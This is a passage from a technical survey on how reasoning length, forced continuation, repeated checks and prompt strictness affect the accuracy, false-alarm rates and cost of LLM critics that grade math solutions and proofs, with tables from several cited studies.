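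Muennighoff and colleagues first tested the technique in early 2025 on s1-32B, a model they made by training Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop, but after "Wait" was added, it reread the word and found three. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, forced continuation raised the score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The score levelled off at six continuations, and forcing continuation too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

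Later tests on solvers (models that solve problems) were less encouraging. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forced continuation made little difference to the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter one. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made five models continue 40 times on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), while for the other three it rose at first and then fluctuated. Continuing turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases, and QwQ and the smallest model more often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

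These results don't establish how forced continuation affects critics. Pandit and colleagues found that critics improved at higher effort settings, but a model set to higher effort from the start may behave differently from one forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

### A trained critic and an untrained one

Khalifa and colleagues tried forced continuation on critics. They compared an ordinary reasoning model, prompted to act as a judge, with ThinkPRM, a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned for checking.

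To make the training data, they had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled every step. They kept a chain of thought only if it gave a verdict on each step in the required format, agreed with all the human labels and was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 chains, which contained about 8,100 step verdicts and averaged 1,037 tokens. They deleted anything the critic had written after its last verdict. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these chains took 1.5 hours on one GPU.

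Khalifa and colleagues tested forced continuation on 200 problems from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. After the critic's first check, they made it continue for up to three more rounds, which began with "Let me double check", "Let's verify again" and "Did I miss something?". They changed the phrase each time because reusing one made the model repeat its previous round.

The untrained judge's score dropped after 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM made better use of the extra tokens. At the same token budget, ThinkPRM scored 7.2% higher than the judge. It also scored 15 points higher than a classic process reward model trained from the same base model on about 90 times as many step labels.

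With 200 solutions, the margin of error on a single score is about 6 points, so the lead over the judge could be much smaller or larger than 7.2%. The test also doesn't show why the judge got worse. It may have overturned correct verdicts, or looped and given none. ThinkPRM's training addressed both problems at once, because every example was accurate, fairly short and complete.

### How much missing verdicts explain

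Khalifa and colleagues also ran each critic without forced continuation and counted the outputs with no usable verdict. The table shows their results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, where the critic had to classify the whole solution as correct or incorrect. Random guessing would score 39.1 here, compared with 50 on balanced F1, so these scores aren't comparable with those in earlier tables.

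| Base model | Untrained score | No usable verdict | ThinkPRM score | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

Training almost eliminated missing verdicts in the three DeepSeek models, which probably explains much of their improvement. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of missing verdicts fell by 11 percentage points and the score rose by 14.5.

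This doesn't fully explain QwQ's results. After training, it failed to give a verdict about twice as often as before, yet its score rose by more than 22 points, so the verdicts it did give must have been much better. Prompting the untrained QwQ to identify the first wrong step before giving an overall verdict had a similar effect. Its score rose from 50.6 to 65.4, although the share of missing verdicts also rose, from 7.9% to 18.3%.

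The quality of the training examples mattered too. Khalifa and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on 128,000 chains whose final verdict was right, without checking the verdicts on individual steps. That critic was clearly worse at guiding a solver than a critic trained on 65,000 chains in which every step verdict was right.

These counts also help estimate how much of QwQ's 21-point gain from majority voting on ProcessBench came from recovering verdicts that single runs failed to give. On OlympiadBench, about 40% of single runs would have had to fail for recovered verdicts to explain the whole gain. The highest failure rate that Khalifa and colleagues found for QwQ there was 18.3%, which would explain only about a third of the gain. The true share could be higher, because the prompts and settings differed between the experiments.

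### Why wrong verdicts tend to come from long chains

When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B acted as an untrained judge, its accurate chains were mostly under 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate chains varied widely in length, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. ThinkPRM's chains were mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

Khalifa and colleagues found that some judges tried to solve the problem from scratch and gave an answer instead of a verdict on the solution. Others kept thinking until they reached the token limit, or got stuck in a loop. QwQ repeated the same two sentences over and over while checking a simple calculation with fractions.

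In another example, the 14-billion DeepSeek judge was checking a 16-step solution about the endless fraction

$$x = 1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cdots}}}$$

The judge noticed that step 6 had multiplied out a bracket wrongly. It then correctly worked out for itself that $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414. But a numerical check gave it 2.414, the value of the first denominator, and it kept trying to reconcile the two numbers without giving a verdict. If the software had prompted the judge for the first wrong step as soon as it objected to step 6, it would probably have answered correctly.

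Some wrong verdicts come from chains that do finish. The same model described part of a flawed geometry solution as "hand-wavy" and then accepted the solution "with some reservations".

These lengths don't show that a judge would do better if it always stopped at 3,000 tokens. Hard solutions take longer to check, and a critic is more likely to misjudge them however long it reasons. A chain may also become long because the critic is already confused.

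The token limit also creates part of the pattern. When Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM to score solutions, they limited its chains to 8,192 tokens. If the untrained judge had the same limit, the peak just below 8,192 tokens probably consists largely of chains that would have run much longer. Those chains have no verdict, so they count as wrong.

Studies of solvers have tested some of these explanations. Zeng and colleagues sampled five solutions to each question and compared right and wrong ones for the same question, so differences in question difficulty couldn't affect the result. The right solutions were still shorter on average, for every model and every collection. The token limit doesn't explain this result, because each solution was allowed 32,000 tokens and raising the limit beyond 16,000 had made little difference. An early wrong turn could still have made a run longer.

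The limit mattered much more in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), which tested two DeepSeek solvers on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The limit stopped about 40% of the chains. Over all chains, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for every additional 512 tokens. Among chains that ended by themselves, it fell by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, so most of the apparent harm from length came from chains that hadn't finished.

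Length and accuracy can also rise together. *Heimdall* (2025) describes a critic whose reasoning chains grew longer during reinforcement learning as its accuracy rose to 94.5%. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning helps, because the training also changed the model's judgment.

### Checking one chain at several points

To separate these causes, researchers can ask for an answer at several points of a single chain. The method works as follows:

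1. The model starts solving a problem as usual.
2. At each checkpoint, the software copies the chain so far, adds the end-of-thinking marker to the copy and asks for an answer.
3. The original chain continues as if nothing had happened.
4. The researcher marks each forced answer right or wrong and compares it with the answer at the end.

Forcing answers at different points in the same chain keeps the problem's difficulty constant and produces an answer even if the chain is unfinished. If the forced answers were right early and wrong later, the model lost a correct answer by continuing. If they stayed right but the chain never ended, the model only failed to finish.

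Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, made Qwen3 answer after every line of its reasoning. The model gave the right answer but finished with a wrong one on 22.1% of the questions in GPQA, a collection of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on 33.3% of the problems in the 2025 AIME. If it had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have scored 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on the AIME instead of 58.3%.

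No real system could stop there, because finding that point requires already having the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues also tested a practical rule that stopped a chain once its answer had stayed the same for a few lines, using models that reason about images. With the shortest wait, the rule cut the average chain from 17.2 lines to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%.

The 22.1% probably includes many lucky guesses. Qwen3 wrote about 125 lines per GPQA question, so it had over 100 chances to choose the right option, and it got 37% of the questions right with no reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues point out that in the image tests, models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. But on an open question, a model may briefly consider the right answer as one of several candidates without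 having good reasons for it.

Zhou and colleagues found much smaller losses. They checked a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answer every 512 tokens and ran four new continuations from the first right answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. Stopping every chain at its best checkpoint, which again requires knowing the answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

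Their problems were easier than GPQA or AIME, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. On OlympiadBench, where the small model solved fewer than half of the problems, only 3.8% of its chains went from an early right answer to a wrong final one. Checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of these losses found in 240 chains from 5 to 7. A third study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), reports that accuracy after full thinking was 9 points below the highest accuracy measured at earlier stopping points. The best stopping point in that comparison was also chosen after seeing the results.

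A forced answer shows only what the model would output at that moment. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into reasoning chains that already had the right answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, only 32% were right, but when they let the chains continue, 94% ended with the right answer. A critic forced to answer while it is still testing an objection could give a similarly misleading verdict.

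### Curves that fall although no answer gets worse

Many graphs of accuracy against length include only the chains still running at each length. Suppose a model is working on ten problems and would answer eight correctly if stopped at 2,000 tokens. Five of the eight correct chains finish at that point. The other five chains have three right answers and two wrong ones, so accuracy among the running chains drops from 80% to 60% even though no answer has changed.

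Zhou and colleagues split the drop into two parts. Let $R$ be the set of chains still running at length $T$, and $R'$ the smaller set still running at a later length $T'$. If $a_R(T)$ is the accuracy of forced answers from the chains in $R$ at length $T$, then

$$a_{R'}(T') - a_R(T) = \bigl[a_{R'}(T') - a_{R'}(T)\bigr] + \bigl[a_{R'}(T) - a_R(T)\bigr].$$

The first bracket covers the same chains over time, so it measures how more thinking affected their answers. The second measures how the remaining chains differ from the full set.

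Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Better answers raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but it dropped by 16.8 as easy problems finished and left the group. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same two effects were a gain of 20 points and a loss of 24.4, for a net fall of 4.4. The answers of running chains also improved over this range in the other four models. The researchers tested the range from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens only on the smallest model. The estimated improvement there was 7.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8.

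This can explain why a critic's long chains are less accurate than its short ones. It probably can't explain the drop in accuracy after 16,000 tokens in the ThinkPRM experiment, because the judge apparently had to keep reasoning on all 200 solutions. The remaining explanations are that the judge sometimes gave no verdict or changed the one it had reached.

Both can happen, even in versions of one model. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports results on MATH-500 for Qwen3-1.7B and several heavily compressed copies of it. The first three columns of figures show accuracy when the software forced an answer after a given number of thinking tokens. The last column shows accuracy when the model had up to 32,000 tokens and was not forced to answer.

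| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Compressed (Q2_K) | 41.4 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| Compressed (QAT-h2) | 40.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 38.8 |

The uncompressed model benefited from longer thinking and hardly needed forcing. Q2_K's forced answers stayed about equally accurate from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the model scored almost 14 points lower without forcing, mainly because it often failed to finish. Longer thinking lowered the accuracy of QAT-h2's forced answers from 45.8% to 37.2%.

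### Forced verdicts for critics

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the closest experiment with judges, which were trained to reason before choosing the better of two responses. If a judge was still thinking when it reached the token limit, the software ended its thinking and allowed it a few more tokens for the verdict. As the limit rose, judges of all three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, became more accurate on RewardBench. Since even an interrupted judge had room to give a verdict, the improvement should mostly reflect better judgments. But the experiment only cut thinking short, so it can't show what happens when a judge keeps thinking after it would have stopped.

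If a critic isn't forced to give a verdict, a test with a small reasoning budget can end up measuring only whether the critic finished within the limit. Laddha and colleagues note that judges that always think first would use an entire 10-token budget on reasoning and never reach a verdict.

Forcing a model to answer doesn't always work either. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model asked for its final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it hit the limit mid-sentence. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) instead has a second model read the end of an unfinished chain and write the final answer in at most 512 tokens. For a critic, the second model would need to read more than the end, because the critic may have found the error earlier. In the endless-fraction example, the judge found the error in step 6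 and then wrote at length about something else.

No published study seems to have forced a critic to give verdicts at several points in one reasoning chain, or to have counted how often a second look changes a right verdict to a wrong one. The closest counts, from the code-review experiment and from Gemini 3.1 Pro's grading of Olympiad proofs, compare separate runs at different effort settings. Two runs can disagree by chance, so these counts don't show what happens when a critic continues a single chain.

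The checkpoint method used for solvers would need some changes before it could be used to study critics. A guessed yes-or-no verdict is right half the time, so a critic that wavers will almost always be right at some checkpoint. Asking the critic for the number of the first wrong step would reduce this problem.

The researchers would also have to report results for correct and flawed solutions separately. A critic that has not yet found an error should return "no error". That verdict is already right for a correct solution, so further thinking can only keep it or replace it with a wrong one, while for a flawed solution it is wrong until the critic finds the mistake. Most solutions in Hard2Verify are flawed, so average accuracy over all of them could rise steadily even as the critic wrongly rejected more of the correct ones.

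## Whether a larger budget makes critics flag correct steps

A critic that looks harder for errors may also flag more correct steps. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long solution. If a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, each independently, it accepts only about 82% of correct ten-step solutions.

How much this matters depends on how many of the solutions are correct. Suppose the 2% critic also rejects 70% of flawed solutions, and every solution has ten steps. On 200 solutions with the make-up of Hard2Verify (158 flawed, 42 correct), it would reject about 111 flawed solutions and 8 correct ones. If 160 of the 200 were correct, it would reject 28 flawed solutions and 29 correct ones. A critic can therefore look reliable on hard proofs and still be wrong in about half of its rejections when most solutions are correct.

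False alarms can also spoil correct work if a model revises its solution after each objection. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of repeated revision on 12 very hard competition problems. It turned some correct solutions into wrong ones but still raised accuracy a lot overall.

### Alarms come in clusters

Real critics reject fewer correct solutions than they would if their false alarms were independent. The table uses Pandit and colleagues' results for Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps. The middle column shows the share of correct nine-step solutions that each critic would accept if its false alarms were independent.

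| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Correct solutions accepted, predicted | Correct solutions accepted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 59% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 32% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 52% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 80% | 97.6% |

Part of the gap comes from the prompt's labelling rule, which requires the critic to mark a step wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake. One mistaken objection can therefore produce a run of flagged steps in the same solution. Nearly two-thirds of the correct steps in Hard2Verify probably belong to flawed solutions, where they mostly come before the first mistake. If a critic objects one step too early in such a solution, it wrongly flags that step but is right to reject the solution.

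The rate of false alarms also depends on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied much less with the source of the solution.

### Longer thinking

People who worry that a larger budget makes critics too harsh often group together longer thinking, a stricter prompt and more checks. To isolate the effect of longer thinking, researchers would have to vary the thinking effort while keeping the critic, prompt and number of checks fixed, and report accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately at each effort level. No published study seems to have done this for steps in mathematical solutions.

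Pandit and colleagues give balanced F1 for each effort setting, but they report the share of correct steps flagged only at the highest setting, where it was 5.7% for GPT-5, 5.5% for gpt-oss-120B and 6.9% for gpt-oss-20B. Even if these models flagged no correct steps at low effort, their false alarm rates rose by at most 7 percentage points. A rise of 5 points per step could still lead critics to flag errors in many correct solutions. Naik and colleagues report that higher effort improved the balanced accuracy of the smaller open models, but they don't say how much of the gain came from correct proofs and how much from flawed ones.

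Three comparisons described earlier report false alarms separately, and none shows a clear rise with a larger budget. They tested GPT-5.5 on advanced proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on code patches, and Qwen3-14B on financial documents. But the GPT-5.5 comparison starts at an already high reasoning setting, and the Claude comparison is small. The Claude models each raised at most three false alarms on 35 correct patches. Three in 35 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 22%, so the comparison could easily have missed a real increase.

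The concern that longer reasoning causes false alarms comes partly from studies of models solving problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used forced continuation and early stopping to hold chains of thought to set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they reached that point sooner on easier problems. If critics behave the same way, forcing them to keep checking would do the most harm on simple, correct solutions. A higher effort setting might not have the same effect, because it lets the critic decide when to stop.

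False alarms could also cause long reasoning chains. *VeriThinker* (2025) treats a solver's decision to re-check its work as a yes-or-no judgement of what it has written so far. Solvers often misjudge correct work as wrong, which makes them check it again. Training models to classify solutions as correct or incorrect made their reasoning much shorter, with no noticeable loss of ability. A critic that wrongly suspects a step may likewise write at length about it, so its long chains would contain more false alarms than its short ones even if thinking longer had caused none of them.

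Long reasoning can also make a judge too lenient. Laddha and colleagues found this in small judges, which followed a solver's argument to a wrong answer.

### Stricter prompts

The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how often a critic rejects correct proofs. Naik and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench with each of their twelve error-hunting prompts. Depending on the prompt, it rejected anywhere from very few to 37.3% of the correct proofs. Under "Extreme Skeptic", one of the strictest prompts, the critic must presume that the proof is incorrect and reject it if there is any doubt about any step. Under a more lenient prompt, the critic checks only whether each stated lemma has a simple counterexample, which led to few false alarms but many missed errors.

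Strictness also doesn't guarantee that the critic finds the real error. With the "Extreme Skeptic" prompt, the model found it in 108 of the 140 flawed proofs that the researchers had used to develop the prompts.

The strict step-by-step prompt that cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% at high effort must have caused many false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, so if the figure is in percentage points and the prompt did not make the model miss more errors, GPT-5.2's acceptance of correct proofs fell by at least 54 points. The small and frontier models in the study differed by only 1.1 points on average in how often they rejected correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may overlook how a proof's overall structure can resolve apparent local inconsistencies.

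The 27.3% drop was the largest for any model and setting, so GPT-5.2 lost less with the same prompt at low effort. Perhaps a critic told to object to every gap finds more gaps when it reasons for longer. One comparison is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason to test effort and strictness together.

Much of the disagreement concerns how much a proof may leave out. Suppose a proof works through one case in full and then states that the second follows by a similar argument. Pandit and colleagues told their human annotators to accept such a step if the argument does carry over. In one of their prompts, Naik and colleagues tell the critic to treat phrases like "the argument extends" as a gap in justification. The same step can therefore be correct under one rule and wrong under the other, however long the critic thinks. The instructions for critics on Hard2Verify don't include the annotators'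 rule, so some of the false alarms there may come from critics applying a stricter one.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports errors made by a verifier that checks whether a solution's reasoning justifies its answer. The researchers inspected 17 solutions on which the verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and found the verifier wrong on 13. It had accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step and rejected three correct ones. Two of those three reused the same pattern of reasoning several times, and the verifier rejected them for not spelling out the analogy.

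### More checks

Extra checks increase false alarms under the any-flag rule. Huang and colleagues measured this on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5-mini rejected 8.3% of the correct proofs with one check and 15.0% with their progressive method. Weaker models generally rejected more correct proofs than stronger ones.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar caution in critics that check each step in a separate call. Solutions that these critics scored highly were more likely to have right final answers than solutions scored highly by critics that judged the whole solution. But the stepwise critics also gave low scores to more of the solutions with right answers.

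A different rule for combining the verdicts can avoid the extra false alarms. The twelve-call ensemble from Naik and colleagues rejects a proof only after five objections. On IMO-GradingBench, it reduced both false alarms and missed errors for the open models, even though it included several of the specialised fault-finding prompts. The increase in false alarms that Huang and colleagues measured therefore comes from letting any single objection cause a rejection, and a user can run more checks without that increase.

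### How many of the alarms are false

All these rates depend on the labels being right. Two research teams went back and read a critic's objections to solutions that were labeled correct.

Kim and colleagues took 90 solutions that had correct final answers but that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had flagged when checking them step by step. The problems came from MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA. They examined the first step the critic had called wrong in each solution and found a real error in 40 of the 90 (44.4%). Scoring that counts every solution with a right answer as correct would have recorded all 90 as false alarms.

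That share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. It may also understate how many of the solutions deserved rejection, because a solution could contain a real mistake even if the first step the critic flagged was correct. Still, the critic's first objection was wrong in 50 of the 90 solutions, which makes it unreliable for locating errors.

Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs from IMO-GradingBench that human graders had given full marks but a critic had rejected under the progressive method. They called the critic's objection critical if it identified an error that undermined the proof, minor if it pointed to something easy to fix, and nonsense if the critic had misunderstood.

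| Critic | Proofs reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

When Gemini 3 Pro rejected a proof that graders had given full marks, it had usually found a mistake they had missed, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's rejections of such proofs were nearly always wrong.

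These counts allow a rough correction of GPT-5-mini's 15% false alarm rate. If the 20 proofs are typical, GPT-5-mini found a critical error in about 7.5% of the proofs with full marks and raised nonsense objections to only about 3%. The remaining 4.5% had minor flaws, and whether a critic should reject those is a matter of taste.

The correction is rough because the sample is small, and the review may favour the critics. The reviewers had developed the method under test, and they read only proofs that had received full marks but that the critic had rejected. They did not look for sound proofs that the graders had marked down, which a strict critic gets undeserved credit for rejecting.

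### What wrong labels do to a curve

Wrong labels can make a critic appear to get worse as it improves. Suppose a share $m$ of the solutions labelled correct actually contain an error. A critic catches a share $c$ of those hidden errors and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the solutions that really are correct. Its measured false alarm rate is

$$(1-m)f + mc.$$

If extra thinking raises $c$ without changing $f$, the measured false alarm rate goes up. With $m$ at 7.5% and $f$ at 3%, the measured rate is 3.5% for a critic that finds 10% of the hidden errors and 9.5% for one that finds 90% of them, although both wrongly flag correct work at the same 3% rate. A perfect critic would have a measured rate of 7.5%.

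This can make a critic's score fall as its budget grows, even when the critic gets better at finding errors. Suppose that at medium effort a critic catches 94% of the labelled errors and 40% of the hidden ones, and at high effort it catches 96% and 80%, with $f$ still at 3%. Its balanced F1 falls from 0.941 to 0.936, because the test counts each hidden error it finds as a false alarm.

This distortion has little effect on weak critics. Expert graders overlooked the hidden errors, so the errors are probably subtle, and a weak critic will usually miss them too. The distortion therefore mainly affects strong critics with large budgets, and it may partly explain some reports that their gains level off. It doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.5's plateau on advanced proofs. It should have made the critic reject more of the supposedly valid proofs, but between the two highest settings, accuracy changed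 by only half a point on valid proofs and half a point on invalid ones.

Whether a rejection counts as a false alarm also depends on the pass mark. On IMO-GradingBench, Naik and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7, as do Huang and colleagues, while Grayzel also accepts a 6. Rejecting a 6-point proof therefore counts as catching an error in the first two studies and as a false alarm in the third. Most models' balanced accuracy changed when Naik and colleagues tried the looser pass mark.

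Huang and colleagues concluded that the human labels were no longer reliable enough to test the strongest models, and left those models out of their experiments on how accuracy scales with the number of checks. They also built a test from 1,054 university-level problems, using GPT-5 to supply the labels. These labels suit tests of weaker critics, but a critic that misses the same errors as GPT-5 will be scored as correct on them.

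### Proofs that a program can check

A program can supply more dependable labels if the proofs are in a formal language. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 300 proofs in propositional logic, with a median length of 29 lines. Half of the proofs were correct. AI models wrote most of them, and the errors in those were the models' own. A theorem prover wrote the other 38, and the researchers inserted errors into some of those.

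The prompt explained the proof language and told the critic to ignore minor syntax errors. The critic had to decide whether the proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type. The table shows how often selected models gave the right verdict, and how often they also described the error correctly when there was one.

| Critic | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error |
|---|---|---|
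| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% |

A critic can reject a flawed proof because of a step that is actually correct. Scoring only the verdict counts this false alarm as a success, but it adds to the gap between the columns. For o3, the gap is 10 points. Some of that comes from errors that o3 located correctly but assigned to the wrong type, so misplaced objections account for somewhat less than 10 points.

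Some of the weakest models rejected more than half of the correct proofs, whereas weak critics on Hard2Verify passed nearly everything. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each scored 23% in the last column. Every correct proof that a model accepts counts towards that score, so each accepted at most about 70 of the 150 correct proofs. The unfamiliar notation may have made ordinary steps look wrong to these two models, or being asked to find an error may have encouraged them to report one.

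Arkoudas and Batzoglou report one result per model, so their figures don't show how false alarms change with effort. Running the same proofs at several effort settings would measure that change without the distortion from graders' mistakes.

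## What the alternatives cost at equal accuracy

Twelve short checks of a proof usually catch more errors than one, but they use about twelve times as much compute. That compute could go to one long check instead, so a fair comparison is between methods that use the same compute or reach the same accuracy.

### Paying to read the proof again

Providers charge one price for each token a model reads (the input) and a higher price for each token it writes (the output). The chain of thought counts as output. If a critic reads $I$ tokens and writes $O$ tokens in each check, at prices of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, then $N$ checks cost

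$$N\,(I\,p_{\text{in}} + O\,p_{\text{out}}).$$

Huang and colleagues count each input token as a fraction of an output token, based on their relative prices. For GPT-5-mini, the fraction is one eighth. Their published costs imply prices of about $2 per million output tokens and $0.25 per million input tokens.

Suppose eight short checks of 1,000 output tokens each are as accurate as one long check of 16,000. The short checks use half as many output tokens in total, but the critic has to read the proof eight times instead of once. The table shows the cost in dollars of checking 1,000 proofs each way at those prices.

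| Input tokens per check | One long check | Eight short checks | Eight short checks, cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32.50 | 20.00 | 16.85 |
| 20,000 | 37.00 | 56.00 | 24.50 |
| 100,000 | 57.00 | 216.00 | 58.50 |

The short checks are cheaper until the input reaches about 9,100 tokens. Beyond that, rereading costs more than the shorter reasoning saves. The last column assumes that the provider caches the input, storing the processed text and charging 90% less for each repeat reading. With that discount, the short checks stay cheaper up to about 91,000 tokens.

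Caching usually works only for the opening text that prompts have in common. Huang and colleagues check a proof passage by passage with a prompt that gives the whole proof first and the passage last, so those calls could share a cache. An ensemble like Naik and colleagues', with twelve calls and eight prompts, would benefit fully only if the proof came before the instructions that differ.

Stepwise checking also rereads a lot of text, because each call contains all the earlier steps. A proof with 30 steps of 100 tokens is 3,000 tokens long, but the 30 calls contain 46,500 tokens of it in total. At GPT-5-mini's prices, that input costs as much as about 5,800 output tokens.

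### Comparisons at a stated budget

Khalifa and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using the reasoning budget. They had ThinkPRM, their trained critic, either check each solution separately two or four times, or reason in one chain that they forced to continue for the same number of rounds. They averaged the scores from the separate checks, then used the critic's scores to choose the best of several solutions.

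The two methods did about equally well, though separate checks did slightly better when there were eight solutions to choose from. Raising the number of separate checks from four to eight made little further difference. The test used only 100 problems, so a small difference could be due to chance. It also measured how often the chosen answer was right, and choosing a right answer is easier than finding the first wrong step.

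Huang and colleagues report a clearer advantage for repeated checks. On all three of their proof collections, repeated checks under the any-flag rule improved GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 more per token than raising its reasoning effort did. Their progressive method, which splits the proof into passages, was even more efficient. They could compare repeated checks with higher effort only on GPT-5-mini, because the Qwen models they tested have no adjustable effort setting.

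Pandit and colleagues' result for gpt-oss-20B seems to show the opposite, favouring one high-effort run over many low-effort ones, but they combined the runs by majority vote. The better choice therefore depends on both the model and how the user combines the verdicts.

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' measured costs for IMO-GradingBench, scaled up to 1,000 proofs.

| Critic and method | Balanced F1 | Dollars per 1,000 proofs | Seconds per proof |
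|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 6.00 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 14.30 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve checks | 0.87 | 71.40 | 79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 1.30 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | 4.90 | 31 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve checks | 0.77 | 17.50 | 127 |

For GPT-5-mini, the progressive method gives most of the improvement for about 8 dollars extra, and the last 0.02 costs another 57 dollars. Qwen3 with the progressive method matches a single check by GPT-5-mini for slightly less money, but it is less useful because nearly all of its objections to proofs with full marks were nonsense.

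Checking can also account for most of the cost of solving a problem. Gemini 3 Pro used 129,000 price-weighted tokens to write solutions to six Olympiad problems without a critic. Repeated checking and rewriting raised this to 985,000 with the progressive method and 1,310,000 with twelve whole-proof checks.

### Waiting time

A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 160 seconds for a 16,000-token check. Eight 1,000-token checks can run in parallel and take about 10 seconds, or as long as the slowest one takes. Someone waiting for a verdict on one proof may therefore prefer the short checks even if they cost more.

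Huang and colleagues' timings don't show this advantage. Twelve checks took GPT-5-mini almost 13 times as long per proof as one check. The researchers allowed every method the same number of simultaneous calls, so with many proofs to grade, the extra checks had to queue. A laboratory already using all its capacity would see the same slowdown.

Some ways of saving money also take longer. A user who runs the checks one at a time can stop at the first objection, but a correct proof has to go through every check in sequence. The progressive method is a compromise, because the checks within each round can run at the same time, but each round has to wait for the one before it.

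### Cheap judges and expensive ones

The price per token can matter more than the number of tokens. In May 2026, Grayzel recorded the cost of grading 200 Olympiad proofs with several models as judges. The first column of percentages shows how often each judge agreed with the human graders in the original run. Grayzel ran the cheap judges three more times, and the next column shows their average agreement over all four runs.

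| Judge | Original run | Four-run average | Dollars per 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 0.71 |
| Majority of these three | 85.5% | 87.4% | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | – | 7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | – | 28.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | 32.45 |

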